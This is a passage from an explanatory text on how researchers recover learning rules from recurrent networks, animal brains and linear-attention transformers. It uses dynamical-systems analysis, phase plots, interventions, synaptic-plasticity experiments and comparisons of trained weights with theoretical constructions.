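A probe can show that a network tracks value without showing how the network updates it. To find the update rule, researchers treat the network as a dynamical system, whose next state depends on its current state and input. The usual method comes from Sussillo and Barak's 2013 paper *Opening the black box*.

The investigator holds the input constant, for example by telling the network at every step that it has just pulled the left arm and won. The next task is to find the fixed points, which are the hidden states that this input leaves unchanged:

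h* = f(h*, x; W)

Investigators can rarely calculate a large network's fixed points from a formula, so they search for them by computer. The search starts from many recorded states and adjusts each one, with the weights held fixed, to reduce the distance the network would move in one step. States where that distance reaches zero are fixed points. States where it becomes very small are also useful, because the activity changes slowly there.

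Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly. If the state has a small displacement d from the fixed point, the displacement one step later is approximately Jd. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each unit's next activity changes when each unit's current activity changes slightly. Along certain directions, J multiplies the displacement by a number called an eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the displacement shrinks by a tenth at every step. With an eigenvalue of 1, it lasts indefinitely, as a running count requires, and with an eigenvalue above 1, it grows.

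In the one-unit learner from earlier, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the fixed point is 1 if every pull wins and 0 if every pull loses. The Jacobian is the number 0.9. A single win leaves the unit 0.1 higher than a loss would have, and after ten more trials the difference has shrunk to about 0.035. The learning rate is 1 minus the Jacobian's eigenvalue, or 0.1.

In a larger network, the investigator can run one step with a reward and one without, both from the same hidden state, and use the probe to measure the difference between the two decoded values. The eigenvalues then show how long that difference will last.

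This calculation also shows why the weights alone may not reveal the learning rate. In a plain recurrent layer, each unit adds up its inputs and squashes the total to between −1 and 1 with the tanh function. Each entry in J is then a weight multiplied by (1 − h²), where h is the receiving unit's new activity. The weight has its full effect when h is 0, but only 19% of that effect when h is 0.9. The same weights can therefore make the network learn quickly in one state and slowly in another, so an investigator also needs to know which states the network visits to work out how fast it learns in practice.

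A network that repeats a task may settle into a loop of states instead of a single point. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such loops in several recurrent designs, including plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The tasks were video games and 10-by-10 grid mazes in which the agent could see only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reached the goal, it went back to the start of the same maze but kept its hidden state, so it could apply what it had learned to its next attempt.

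Once the agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced a closed loop. When the researchers disturbed the state, it usually returned to the loop, although in two games with many moving objects the return could take much longer. They also followed pairs of runs that began with a tiny difference. Over 1,000 steps, the difference shrank in trained networks and grew in random ones. For one maze agent, they calculated the Jacobian at 50 successive states around the loop, leaving out the effect of the inputs, and found that small disturbances would shrink at every one.

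The repeated journeys alone might have forced the activity into a loop. To check this, Li and colleagues started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly played it the same observations. It settled into many stable loops, but most produced the wrong actions and couldn't have continued in a real maze. Some produced the actions needed to generate those observations, and the researchers found no such loops in random networks. This is good evidence that training shaped the loops. But the agent settles into a loop after it has found its route, so the loop doesn't reveal the rule the agent used to find it.

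### A phase plot of the learning rule

An investigator can see the rule by plotting the change in a decoded value against its current level. Each trial adds one point, coloured by whether the network won or lost. This is a simple phase plot, which shows how a system moves from each of its possible states.

For the prediction-error rule with learning rate α and rewards of 1 or 0, the changes are

after a reward: ΔV = α(1 − V)

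after no reward: ΔV = −αV

If α is constant, the points fall on two parallel straight lines. With α at 0.1, the reward line falls from +0.1 at V = 0 to 0 at V = 1, and the no-reward line falls from 0 to −0.1 over the same range. Both lines have a slope of −0.1 and they are 0.1 apart, so the size of the slope and the gap between the lines both give the learning rate. Each line crosses zero at a fixed point, which is V = 1 for an unbroken run of rewards and V = 0 for an unbroken run without reward.

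A Bayesian learner's rate changes as it collects evidence. Mikulik and colleagues' ideal learner adds each result to its counts, and from this one can work out how far its estimate moves. If it starts with a uniform prior and has already pulled the arm n times, the estimate moves by

ΔV = (r − V) / (n + 3)

This is the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 1/3 on the first pull, 1/4 on the second, and so on. The table compares the two learners at the same estimates.

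| Estimate before the pull | Earlier pulls of the arm | Constant rate of 0.1: win / loss | Bayesian: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.050 / −0.050 | +0.167 / −0.167 |
| 0.50 | 8 | +0.050 / −0.050 | +0.045 / −0.045 |
| 0.70 | 8 | +0.030 / −0.070 | +0.027 / −0.064 |
| 0.70 | 18 | +0.030 / −0.070 | +0.014 / −0.033 |

With a constant learning rate, the current estimate and the latest result are enough to predict the change. For the Bayesian learner, an estimate of 0.50 can lead to a large or small change, depending on how many pulls it is based on. The Bayesian learner's points form a fan of lines that become flatter and closer together as the number of pulls rises. Colouring the points by the number of earlier pulls would sort them into separate pairs of lines, which would show that the network also tracks uncertainty.

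Other changes in the learning rate leave different patterns. If a network learns faster from wins than from losses, the lines are straight but have different slopes. If the rate depends on the current value, the lines curve. If a network learns faster when the arms keep swapping, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson's did, both lines should be steeper in the volatile half of an episode than in the stable half.

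If a learner knows that one arm is good and the other bad, and only has to work out which, its updates after a win form a hump, with the largest changes at intermediate levels of confidence. Suppose the good arm pays 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, ignoring any chance that the arms have just swapped. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the left arm is the good one, a win on that arm raises that estimate by about 11 percentage points. The same win raises it by 20 points from 50%, and by about 5 from 90%. The prediction-error rule makes its largest change when a win is most surprising, but this learner changes little when it is confident that the arm is bad.

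Probe errors can distort the plot. If the decoded value is too high by chance on one trial, it will usually be lower on the next, even if the network has learned nothing in between. Suppose the true learning rate is 0.1, and a tenth of the variation in the decoded value is random error, independent across trials. Both lines will then have a slope of −0.19, making the learning rate look almost twice as high as it is. The gap between the lines stays at 0.1 if the investigator assigns wins and losses at random. For a constant-rate learner, the size of the slope should equal the gap, so a mismatch suggests that the probe is inaccurate or the rule is wrong.

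Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used plots like these to recover learning rules from choices. They trained GRU networks, often with only one to four units, on eight datasets to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. On the animal tasks, the networks predicted choices better than any of more than 30 standard learning models with the same number of changing quantities. Two units were enough for two monkeys that completed 15,500 trials between them, while a harder task with 17 mice needed four.

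The comparison is somewhat uneven because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a standard model has 2 to 10. To guard against overfitting, Ji-An and colleagues scored every model on trials it hadn't trained on. They also fitted the networks to artificial learners with known rules. The tiny networks predicted those learners as well as the true rule did, and the best network had as many units as the rule had changing quantities.

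Plotting a one-unit network fitted to one monkey gave curved lines, which means that the learning rate depended on the animal's current preference. (The plot used the log odds of choosing one action over the other instead of a value.) A two-unit network revealed something more unusual. When a choice went unrewarded, its value moved towards the value of the other option and not towards zero:

Q(chosen) becomes Q(chosen) + α₀ × (Q(other) − Q(chosen))

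None of the standard models included this. When the researchers added it to one of them, that model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did. This is probably as close as any of these studies comes to recovering an unknown learning rule, because the researchers derived an equation from a network's activity that others can test. But the networks learned only from the animals' choices, so the equation describes behaviour and may not match what happens in a monkey's brain.

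Ji-An and colleagues then trained a meta-RL network on a two-stage task, similar to the one where Wang and Kurth-Nelson were unsure whether their network was planning. The network's plot looked like that of a Bayesian learner working out which second stage was currently the good one, rather than that of a model-based reinforcement learner. This makes it more likely that Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network wasn't planning either.

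The match with the Bayesian learner wasn't perfect. Each level of preference led to a range of changes instead of one, because the network's activity still held traces of the exact order of past events. Mikulik and colleagues, using a different method, had suspected that their networks also kept such traces.

Small networks are easy to plot because they have few changing quantities. Ji-An and colleagues needed networks of 5 to 20 units to best predict human choices. For these, they used regression to estimate how each quantity affects the next change in the others, which loses the detailed shape of the curves. They acknowledge the approach may be hard to scale to more complex tasks. It also can't reveal a rule that the network never uses in the test episodes.

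### Changing the decoded variable

Even a perfect probe and a clean phase plot show only correlation. A bandit network could contain an extra unit that correctly calculates the left arm's value but has no connections to the rest of the network. A probe would find this unit and its phase plot would be perfect, but removing it would not change the network's behaviour.

An intervention changes or silences part of the internal activity to test whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. With a linear probe, the smallest shift that raises the decoded value by an amount c is

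h becomes h + c × w / |w|²

where w is the list of the probe's weights and |w|² is the sum of their squares. The investigator makes this shift in the middle of an episode and lets the network continue.

Suppose the suspected rule is prediction error with a rate of 0.1, the left arm's value is 0.5, and the intervention raises it to 0.7. If so, the network should immediately choose the left arm more often, about as often as if it had learned the higher value from rewards. If its next pull of that arm wins, the value should rise by 0.03, rather than the 0.05 expected without the intervention. The added 0.2 should also shrink by a tenth with each pull of the arm, leaving about 0.07 after ten pulls.

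If only the first prediction holds, the investigator has probably found a signal that influences the current choice but isn't the estimate the network stores and updates. Testing all three is much more informative than checking only whether the choice changes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson took a first step towards this by lowering the activity of two units, which reduced the network's measured learning rate.

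One control is to shift the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. If the effect isn't much smaller, the network may simply be reacting to being disturbed. Large shifts can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works. It is safer to copy the relevant part of the hidden state from another episode in which the arm actually had a value of 0.7.

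Failed interventions are also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the value that the probe didn't use. Changing one copy may then have little effect, even though the network depends on the value.

Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their maze agents by altering the hidden state as well as reading it. They first identified the directions in hidden-state space that best matched the shape of the agent's routes. Then they took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on the best route, kept only its activity along those directions, and randomised the rest. With this altered state, the agent skipped its usual exploration and followed the route straight away. The most common time to settle on the route fell from about 250 steps to about 50.

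When they instead randomised only those directions, the agent had to explore as if it had no knowledge of the maze. The chosen directions were therefore both sufficient and necessary to guide the agent. This is strong evidence about where these networks store what they have learned, and the same logic applies to language models. It doesn't identify a learning rule, because the researchers intervened on knowledge the agent had already gained. They leave for future work how rewards move the hidden state towards the right loop.

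## Experiments in brains that separate synaptic change from activity

Li and colleagues could randomise part of a maze agent's hidden state while its weights stayed fixed. Nobody can do quite the same in a living brain, because synapses, the connections between neurons, can change strength at any moment. Neuroscientists instead block one kind of change at a time and see which kind of learning suffers. Some have done this to test whether the prefrontal cortex runs its own inner RL procedure.

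### The 2018 hypothesis

In the standard account of learning from reward, dopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error, which adjusts synapses in the striatum. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex suggested that its activity also tracked rewards and updated values, so the brain seemed to have two reinforcement learning systems. Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one.

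"Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System" treats the prefrontal cortex, and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, as one recurrent network, with synapses as the weights and neural firing as the hidden state. In this model, dopamine slowly tunes the synapses over many related tasks. The tuned network then learns each new task through its activity, using a procedure that can differ from the one that trained it.

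The researchers wanted to explain six sets of earlier findings:

- Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys encode the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options.
- People learn faster when reward probabilities keep changing, and activity in one prefrontal region tracks how changeable they are.
- When one of two targets stops giving a reward, monkeys' dopamine neurons immediately respond differently to the other target too.
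- People and rodents behave like model-based learners on the two-step task, and prediction errors in the human striatum fit that kind of learning.
- Harlow's monkeys, after enough practice, needed only one trial to learn each new pair of objects.
- Blocking dopamine while animals received food from a lever made them choose that lever less often, and stimulating it when the lever gave no food had the opposite effect.

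Wang and Kurth-Nelson's artificial networks reproduced the general pattern of each finding. But the researchers had picked the findings to illustrate the theory, so these matches show only that the theory could be true.

They also made two testable predictions. If dopamine builds the prefrontal procedure, disrupting dopamine during early training should keep model-based behaviour from developing. If dopamine neurons get their information about a task from the prefrontal cortex, silencing that region should remove the information from their signals.

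### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test so far, in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region whose neurons encode value. Mice licked one of two spouts for water. On each trial, one spout received a drop with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.1, or the probabilities were 0.525 and 0.175. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials, and a drop stayed available until the mouse collected it.

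Mice learn in two ways in this task. Within a session, a mouse has to work out which side is currently better. Over weeks, it improves at this by learning to base its choices on recent rewards. The hypothesis is that the slow improvement needs synaptic change, while the fast tracking needs only activity.

The researchers blocked synaptic change with a light-activated protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII. Synapses need CaMKII to begin long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in their strength. The inhibitor stops new potentiation but leaves existing potentiation in place, so it is roughly the biological equivalent of setting a network's learning rate to zero.

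Hattori and colleagues shone the light into the orbitofrontal cortex of five mice for three seconds after every choice, throughout 30 training sessions. Five control mice from the same litters received the light without the inhibitor. The groups performed about equally for the first five days. After that, the treated mice chose the better side less often than the controls and relied less on past rewards, and the difference was still there in the last ten days.

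The block delayed learning but did not prevent it. Other brain regions may also have been learning the task, or orbitofrontal synapses may have changed in ways that don't need CaMKII. The researchers checked whether the treatment had damaged the neurons and found normal firing rates. They also found normal value coding after 30 sessions of the block, which counts against the idea that this plasticity builds the value code. But that recording compared one treated mouse with one control, so it is weak evidence either way.

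Hattori and colleagues then trained another five mice without the block until their behaviour was stable, which took at least 17 days. They then applied the block on ten days, alternating with ten control days, and detected no effect on performance or on the use of past rewards. If the mice had been storing each new value by long-term potentiation in this region, the block should have disrupted their choices on the same day. Five mice are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result clearly differs from that in the mice that were still learning.

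### Silencing activity and looking for values

The researchers also silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in six expert mice, using light to activate its inhibitory neurons on about 13% of trials. The light came on half a second into the interval after the previous trial and stayed on until the mouse could choose again. On these trials, the mice almost stopped using past rewards. Their choices still followed a preference for one side, which was unrelated to recent rewards and drifted slowly over days. The same light had no significant effect in five mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein needed to activate the neurons.

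This shows that expert mice need orbitofrontal activity to use what they have learned about the current rewards, but not that the activity is where they store it. If it were the only store, silencing the region for several seconds should have worked like resetting an artificial network's hidden state, and the mice would have had to start learning again. Instead, silencing affected only the next choice, and their use of past rewards largely recovered on the trials that followed. Something else probably kept the learned values in the meantime, and Hattori and colleagues think other brain regions help to maintain them.

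The researchers also trained five artificial networks on the same task. Each had 100 recurrent units, 50 for choosing and 50 for estimating future reward. Unlike Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks, they had no LSTM gates, so they could carry information forward only through their recurrent connections. Training changed the weights only after each 500-trial session, yet the networks still learned to follow the better side within a session. Silencing 30% of the units just before a choice made the networks rely less on past rewards and more on a fixed bias, as silencing did in the mice.

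The resemblance is suggestive, but the researchers had designed the networks so that activity was the only place to store values within a session. Unlike the mice, the networks learned to return to a neglected side because a drop was increasingly likely to be waiting there.

To find value signals in the mice, Hattori and colleagues recorded orbitofrontal neurons in another seven animals. To avoid coincidental matches from slow drift, they used a decoder that predicts the change in value from the change in activity between one trial and the next:

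v(t) − v(t−1) is predicted from h(t) − h(t−1)

For the two slow signals in the earlier example, 200 trials were equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. Their changes from one trial to the next are almost independent, so analysing the changes instead raises that number to about 195. When the researchers paired activity with values from the wrong session, the new decoder's accuracy was close to zero, and closer to it than a standard decoder's.

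With the right pairing, the researchers could decode the difference between the two sides' values, the sum of those values, and the value of the side just chosen. All three signals lasted until the next choice. They were also present when the researchers analysed only rewarded trials or only left choices, so the decoder wasn't just detecting the last reward or action.

The researchers followed the same groups of neurons across training. The signals for the sum and the chosen value grew stronger, and the pattern of activity that encoded each value became more stable as the mouse's strategy stabilised. The difference signal, which should matter most for choosing a side, grew significantly in the artificial networks but not in the mice.

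These results are partly encouraging for someone who could see only the connections. An expert mouse's orbitofrontal synapses already seem to support the fast procedure, since blocking further potentiation did not visibly impair it. A complete map of those synapses might therefore contain much of the learning rule, though it probably wouldn't show which side the mouse currently preferred. The study did not test whether a rule could be read from synapses.

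### A new rule in rats' prefrontal activity

Hattori's mice became better at tracking rewards that changed without warning. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when animals have to learn a different rule for updating values. Four rats searched for food in a maze with three patches. Each patch had two food ports, with reward probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

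The rats first spent one to two weeks on a version of the task where visiting a patch did not use up its food. The researchers then added a depletion rule. As a rat went back and forth between the two ports in a patch, the chance of food fell, and it recovered only when the rat went to another patch. A reward now signalled that the patch was about to get worse, so repeating a choice that had just been rewarded was no longer a good strategy.

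Each rat completed about 9,500 trials under this rule. The rats began leaving good patches sooner, even straight after a reward, and visiting a poorer patch briefly before returning to the best one. Sun and colleagues fitted a behavioural model that included a depletion factor, where 1 means the rat expects no depletion. The fitted factor started near 1 and fell close to the true value of 0.8.

The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex. From this activity, they decoded what they call switch value, which measures how attractive it is to leave the current patch. When a rat returned to a patch it had earlier depleted, the switch value dropped before the rat found out whether there was food, and it dropped much further on days five to seven than on the first day. This larger drop occurred in three of the four rats, and suggests that they expected the patch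 to have recovered. Finding food on arrival lowered the switch value on the first day, but by days five to seven the value rose even after a reward.

The decoder was trained only on trials where the rat stayed in its patch, so the drop on returning to a patch can't have come from fitting the decoder to return trials. This argument is weaker for the second result, which depends partly on a trial where the rat stayed. The decoder's training values for such trials came from a behavioural model that already allowed for depletion.

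On average, individual neurons encoded value about as strongly before and after the rats learned the rule. After learning, the activity of the whole population moved differently during a trial, and measuring how strongly each neuron encoded value would have missed this change.

Sun and colleagues did not measure synapses. The rats kept the rule from one day to the next, so learning it must have caused some lasting change, presumably in connections. But the changed connections could be in another region that sends signals to the medial prefrontal cortex. Someone who examined only the synapses within the recorded area might find no change, even though activity there clearly follows the new rule.

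### Rewards that work without dopamine

Under the 2018 hypothesis, dopamine trains the prefrontal network. The hypothesis leaves open whether dopamine also carries information about each reward to that network as the reward arrives, because other signals, such as the taste of juice, could do the same. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) tested what dopamine contributes once an animal knows a task well.

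They trained 18 mice on a version of the two-step task whose second stages were an upper and a lower port. A mouse could learn the value of each port separately or treat the task as having one hidden state, namely which port was currently good.

Both strategies explained the mice's choices about equally well, but they predict different dopamine signals. A mouse that learns the values separately learns nothing about the lower port from a reward at the upper one, whereas a mouse that infers a hidden state expects less from the lower port after that reward. When the next trial after such a reward led to the lower port, the dopamine response was smaller, as the hidden-state account predicts.

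So dopamine carried a prediction error based on knowledge of the task. But when Blanco-Pozo and colleagues activated or inhibited dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome, the mice's later choices did not change. Real rewards strongly affected those choices, so the mice must have been learning about the hidden state from the reward itself and not from the dopamine it released.

This result fits the idea that the fast procedure doesn't depend on dopamine changing synapses after each trial, but fits less well with the suggestion that dopamine signals each reward to the prefrontal network. It contrasts with the lever experiment on Wang and Kurth-Nelson's list, where changing dopamine did change choices. The difference may be because the mice in the two-step task were highly trained and could infer the answer. Dopamine may matter more when animals decide how long to stay at a food source.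 Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026) used artificial dopamine signals as fictive rewards for mice in such a task, and argue in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations* that dopamine shapes these decisions.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next, and the basal ganglia learn values and actions from prediction errors. Kuo and colleagues' predictive networks had a similar division of roles. In the 2018 hypothesis, by contrast, reward prediction errors also train the prefrontal network. Both kinds of training produce a recurrent network that tracks the state of the task in its activity, so even a good map of cortical connections might not show which kind produced it.

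The experiment doesn't show whether the mice held the hidden state in activity, because it rules out only synaptic change driven by dopamine at the moment of the outcome, and synapses can change in many other ways.

### Storing values in fast-changing synapses

One such way, short-term plasticity, can also happen despite Hattori and colleagues' block, as they acknowledge. A synapse that has just been active can release more or less neurotransmitter for a short time afterwards, and this doesn't depend on CaMKII in the way that long-term potentiation does. In their task, at least seven seconds passed between one choice and the next chance to choose. Altered synapses could hold a value through that gap while the neurons were quiet, which would also help to explain why silencing the region did not erase what the mice knew.

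A single connection is enough to illustrate this. Let c be its strength, let a be 1 if the player has just pulled a particular arm and 0 otherwise, and let r be the reward:

c becomes 0.9 × c + 0.1 × a × r

If c is 0.5 and the arm gives a reward of 1, c rises to 0.55, exactly as the activity of the one-unit learner did earlier. The player can look up the value later by sending a signal through the connection. In between, every unit can be silent. (In this bare version, c also fades while the player pulls other arms.)

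In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) showed that a full meta-RL system can work this way. Training sets the numbers that control how connections change, and the connections then change at every step of a task. Each change depends on the connections' current strengths and on the current activity, which includes the last action and reward. No activity carries over from one step to the next, so the connections are the only memory.

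A network with just 20 neurons solved a version of Harlow's task perfectly. Its connections changed most after inputs that carried a reward or a penalty. The researchers also compared the design with *RL²*, which stores what it learns in recurrent activity, on a maze task. An agent that could see only the nearest squares had to find a hidden target in an unfamiliar maze, and each time it succeeded, it restarted from a random place. The self-modifying network earned an average of 86.5 points in 100 steps, compared with 77.7 for *RL²* and 3.8 for random moves. Scores varied by nearly 50 points either way, so the advantage over *RL²* may not be meaningful. But storing knowledge in connections worked at least about as well as storing it in activity.

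Neuroscientists have started to build similar models. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* uses a simplified recurrent network to represent the hippocampus and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, with synapses whose strength varies with their recent activity. The network reproduced key features of how animals learn a goal and then switch to a new one. These models show that the mechanism could work in a brain, but not that the mice in Hattori's task used it.

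Fast-changing connections also make it harder to separate weights from hidden state. In the single-connection example, 0.9 and 0.1 are weights, because training would set them and they never change during the task. The strength c is a connection, but it behaves like part of the hidden state, because it changes with each reward and does not define the learning rule. The recurrent equation still holds if h includes c.

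In the frozen-weight test, an investigator who froze c along with the weights would stop the network from learning, and might wrongly conclude that it contained no inner RL procedure. Someone who recorded only the units could miss the stored value. The safe approach is to freeze only the values set by training and to record everything else that changes.

### Connections that change as animals learn

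Some animals store what they have learned about rewards in their synapses. Fruit flies, like Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network, divide their choices between options roughly in proportion to the reward each has given. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* traces this behaviour to changes at one identified set of synapses in the fly's brain. The same pattern of choices can therefore come from activity in the network and from synaptic changes in the fly. Measuring those synapses before and after learning could reveal what the fly had learned about the options.

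Mammals may also change their connections quickly. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a March 2026 preprint, Daie, Aitken and colleagues trained mice to move a water spout using the activity of one neuron in the motor cortex. (The co-authors include Botvinick and Kurth-Nelson, who helped to develop the 2018 hypothesis.) The researchers picked a different neuron each day, so the mice had to learn again which activity worked.

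The mice learned this within minutes. By the 40th trial, the chosen neuron's average response had more than doubled, and the success rate had risen by 23 percentage points. Most nearby neurons changed little.

Learning this fast might depend on changes in activity alone. To check, Daie and colleagues mapped how strongly neurons influenced one another. At the end of each session, they used light to stimulate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and measured how other neurons responded. They compared the maps from consecutive days for 12 pairs of sessions in six mice.

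They first used artificial networks to work out what to expect. If learning changes connections within the motor cortex, pairs of neurons whose activity becomes more correlated should also come to influence each other more. If learning changes only the inputs from other regions, changes in correlation and influence should be unrelated. In the mice they were related, which suggests that learning changed connections within the motor cortex. The biggest changes involved neurons active before a trial began.

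The relationship was very weak, with a correlation of about 0.06, so changes in correlated activity explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in how influence changed. With 82,000 combinations of stimulated groups and responding neurons, even a link this small can be statistically significant. The mice learned within minutes, but the maps were made a day apart, so some of the change could have happened after the session. Daie and colleagues also accept that other regions may have contributed to the learning.

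If the result holds up, an investigator who recorded only activity during the session could mistake synaptic learning for an inner procedure that runs on fixed connections. A single map of the connections would not be enough either, because it mixes the effects of the day's learning with those of everything the mouse learned before. Daie and colleagues needed two maps to separate these effects, and they made both by stimulating a working brain and recording its response.

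## Reading the learning rule from weights when theory predicts their form

Daie and colleagues had to estimate connections by stimulating a working brain, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read every weight exactly. Interpreting the weights is harder. It is easiest when theory already predicts which weights a particular learning rule would need, because an investigator can then compare the trained weights with the prediction.

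### Linear units and mixed values

Take a unit that stores the value of one arm, Q, and updates it after each reward r:

Q becomes 0.8Q + 0.2r

This is the same as Q + 0.2(r − Q), the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.2. As with the earlier one-unit learner, the investigator can read that rate from the weights and then calculate what the unit will do. If Q starts at 0.5, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 change it to 0.60, then 0.68, then 0.544.

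Reading the weights also distinguishes this learner from a unit whose activity simply decays, because one weight is 0.2 in the learner and 0 in the decaying unit. A recording of unrewarded trials can't distinguish the two.

Training needn't keep each value in its own unit, though. Suppose a network tracks two sources of reward, with a learning rate of 0.2 for Q₁ and 0.5 for Q₂. One unit stores their sum, s = Q₁ + Q₂, and another stores their difference, d = Q₁ − Q₂. When no reward arrives, Q₁ keeps 0.8 of its level and Q₂ keeps 0.5, so the two units follow

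s becomes 0.65s + 0.15d

d becomes 0.15s + 0.65d

None of these four weights is 0.8 or 0.5, even though the network learns exactly as it would with one value per unit. Mixing values this way never changes the eigenvalues of the table of weights, which here are 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8 and 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. Subtracting each from 1 gives the two learning rates. The input weights then show which reward updates each value, and the output weights show which choices that value affects.

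The same calculation works for a linear network of any size. But a purely linear network performs poorly on bandit tasks because it treats every step alike, so it can't hold one arm's value steady while it updates the other's.

Adding a tanh to the unit means that the learning rate can no longer be read from the weights alone, because the tanh scales each weight's effect by the earlier factor of 1 − h², where h is the unit's new activity. With the same self-weight of 0.8, the unit retains 0.8 of a small change in its previous state when h is near 0, but only 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15, when h is 0.9. If the learning rate is 1 minus the retained fraction, it rises from 0.2 to about 0.85 with the same weights.

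This is only loosely a learning rate, because the squashing also weakens the effect of a reward, from 0.2 to about 0.04. At 0.9 the unit forgets quickly but barely responds to new rewards, and no single value of α describes both. We also can't tell from the weights how often this happens. With rewards of 0 or 1 as its only input, the unit never gets above about 0.58, so it would need some other input, such as another unit, to reach 0.9.

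### How an attention layer takes a gradient step

Researchers have had more success with transformers whose attention layers they simplified. In an attention layer, each token produces a query as well as a key and a value, and the layer compares the query with the stored keys. Standard attention passes these comparisons through the softmax function, which turns them into positive proportions that add up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the comparisons directly:

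output = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + vₙ(kₙ·q)

Here k·q means multiplying the matching entries of the key and the query and adding up the results.

Now suppose the input sequence contains n examples, each with an input x and a target y, followed by a new input x* whose target the network has to predict. One approach is to fit a linear rule, y = w·x, by gradient descent. If w starts at zero, the error on each example is just its target. A step of size η that reduces half the sum of the squared errors therefore moves w to

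w = η(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ)

and the prediction for the new input becomes

w·x* = ηy₁(x₁·x*) + ηy₂(x₂·x*) + … + ηyₙ(xₙ·x*)

This is the formula for linear attention, with the example inputs as keys, the new input as the query, and the targets multiplied by η as values.

For instance, let the examples be x = (1, 0) with y = 2, and x = (0, 1) with y = −1. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent moves w from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5), which predicts 0.5 for the new input (1, 1). In the attention layer, the values are 1 and −0.5. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the layer also outputs 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

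The rule that fits both examples is w = (2, −1), which would predict 1, so this step has gone halfway. The next step needs the remaining errors, which the layer can calculate by predicting each example's target in the same way and subtracting the prediction from the target. This leaves errors of 1 and −0.5. A second layer that attends to these errors adds 0.25 to the prediction, bringing it to 0.75. The network never stores w itself, and its progress appears in its activity as shrinking errors.

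### Comparing trained weights with the construction

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out the weights that make a linear attention layer do this, then checked whether training would find them. Each token held an input and its target side by side. Two tables of numbers determine what such a layer does. One, the product of the key and query weights, should have equal entries on the diagonal for the inputs and zeros everywhere else. The other, the product of the value and output weights, should only pass on the targets, scaled by the learning rate.

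In most experiments, the network saw ten examples with ten input numbers each. Every task used a new random linear rule. Training penalised only the error on the final prediction and did not require the network to reach that prediction by gradient descent.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer made almost the same predictions as a layer with the constructed weights, and its predictions changed in almost the same way when the researchers changed the new input. The two layers also performed equally well or badly on inputs from a wider range than in training. Since different algorithms can behave alike, von Oswald and colleagues then compared the layers' weights.

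The researchers had to correct for scale first, because doubling every entry in one table and halving every entry in the other leaves the layer's output unchanged. After this correction, the match was visible by eye. They also averaged the trained and constructed weights, and the averaged layer did as well as either original. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that works badly, so this is good evidence that the two sets of weights implement the same solution. Only the visual comparison would count as a weight-based audit, though, because testing the averaged layer meant running it.

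A single layer of linear attention has few ways to use the examples, and the researchers suggest that a gradient step is the best it can do, so the match is less surprising than it would be in a more flexible network. The layer's output can also be described as kernel smoothing, a sum of known targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. For one step from w = 0, both descriptions give the same numbers, so inspecting the weights can't favour either. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that kernel smoothing is a limited description because it doesn't cover deeper networks, which reduce the errors over several layers.

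Those deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step small enough to be safe in the steepest direction makes little progress in the shallow ones. The trained networks partly corrected for this by transforming the inputs between steps. The transformation changes each direction's steepness, λ, to

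λ(1 − γλ)²

With γ at 0.1, steepnesses of 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, so a single step size suits both directions much better.

When a two-layer network used the same weights in both layers, the researchers could read γ from those weights. It was 0.179 in networks trained with 10 examples per task, 0.099 with 25, 0.056 with 50 and 0.029 with 100. These values are close to the best values they calculated from the steepnesses in each set of tasks. This weight reading is impressive because it recovers a setting of the learned algorithm and explains why training produced that value.

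### What happens without the simplifications

The comparison became harder when the layers could have different weights. von Oswald and colleagues could still match the behaviour of a five-layer network almost perfectly by tuning a step size and a γ for each layer. But the scales of different layers affected one another, and even with a simple correction, averaging the weights usually made the network worse. So although the algorithm may well have been the same, they could no longer show this from the weights.

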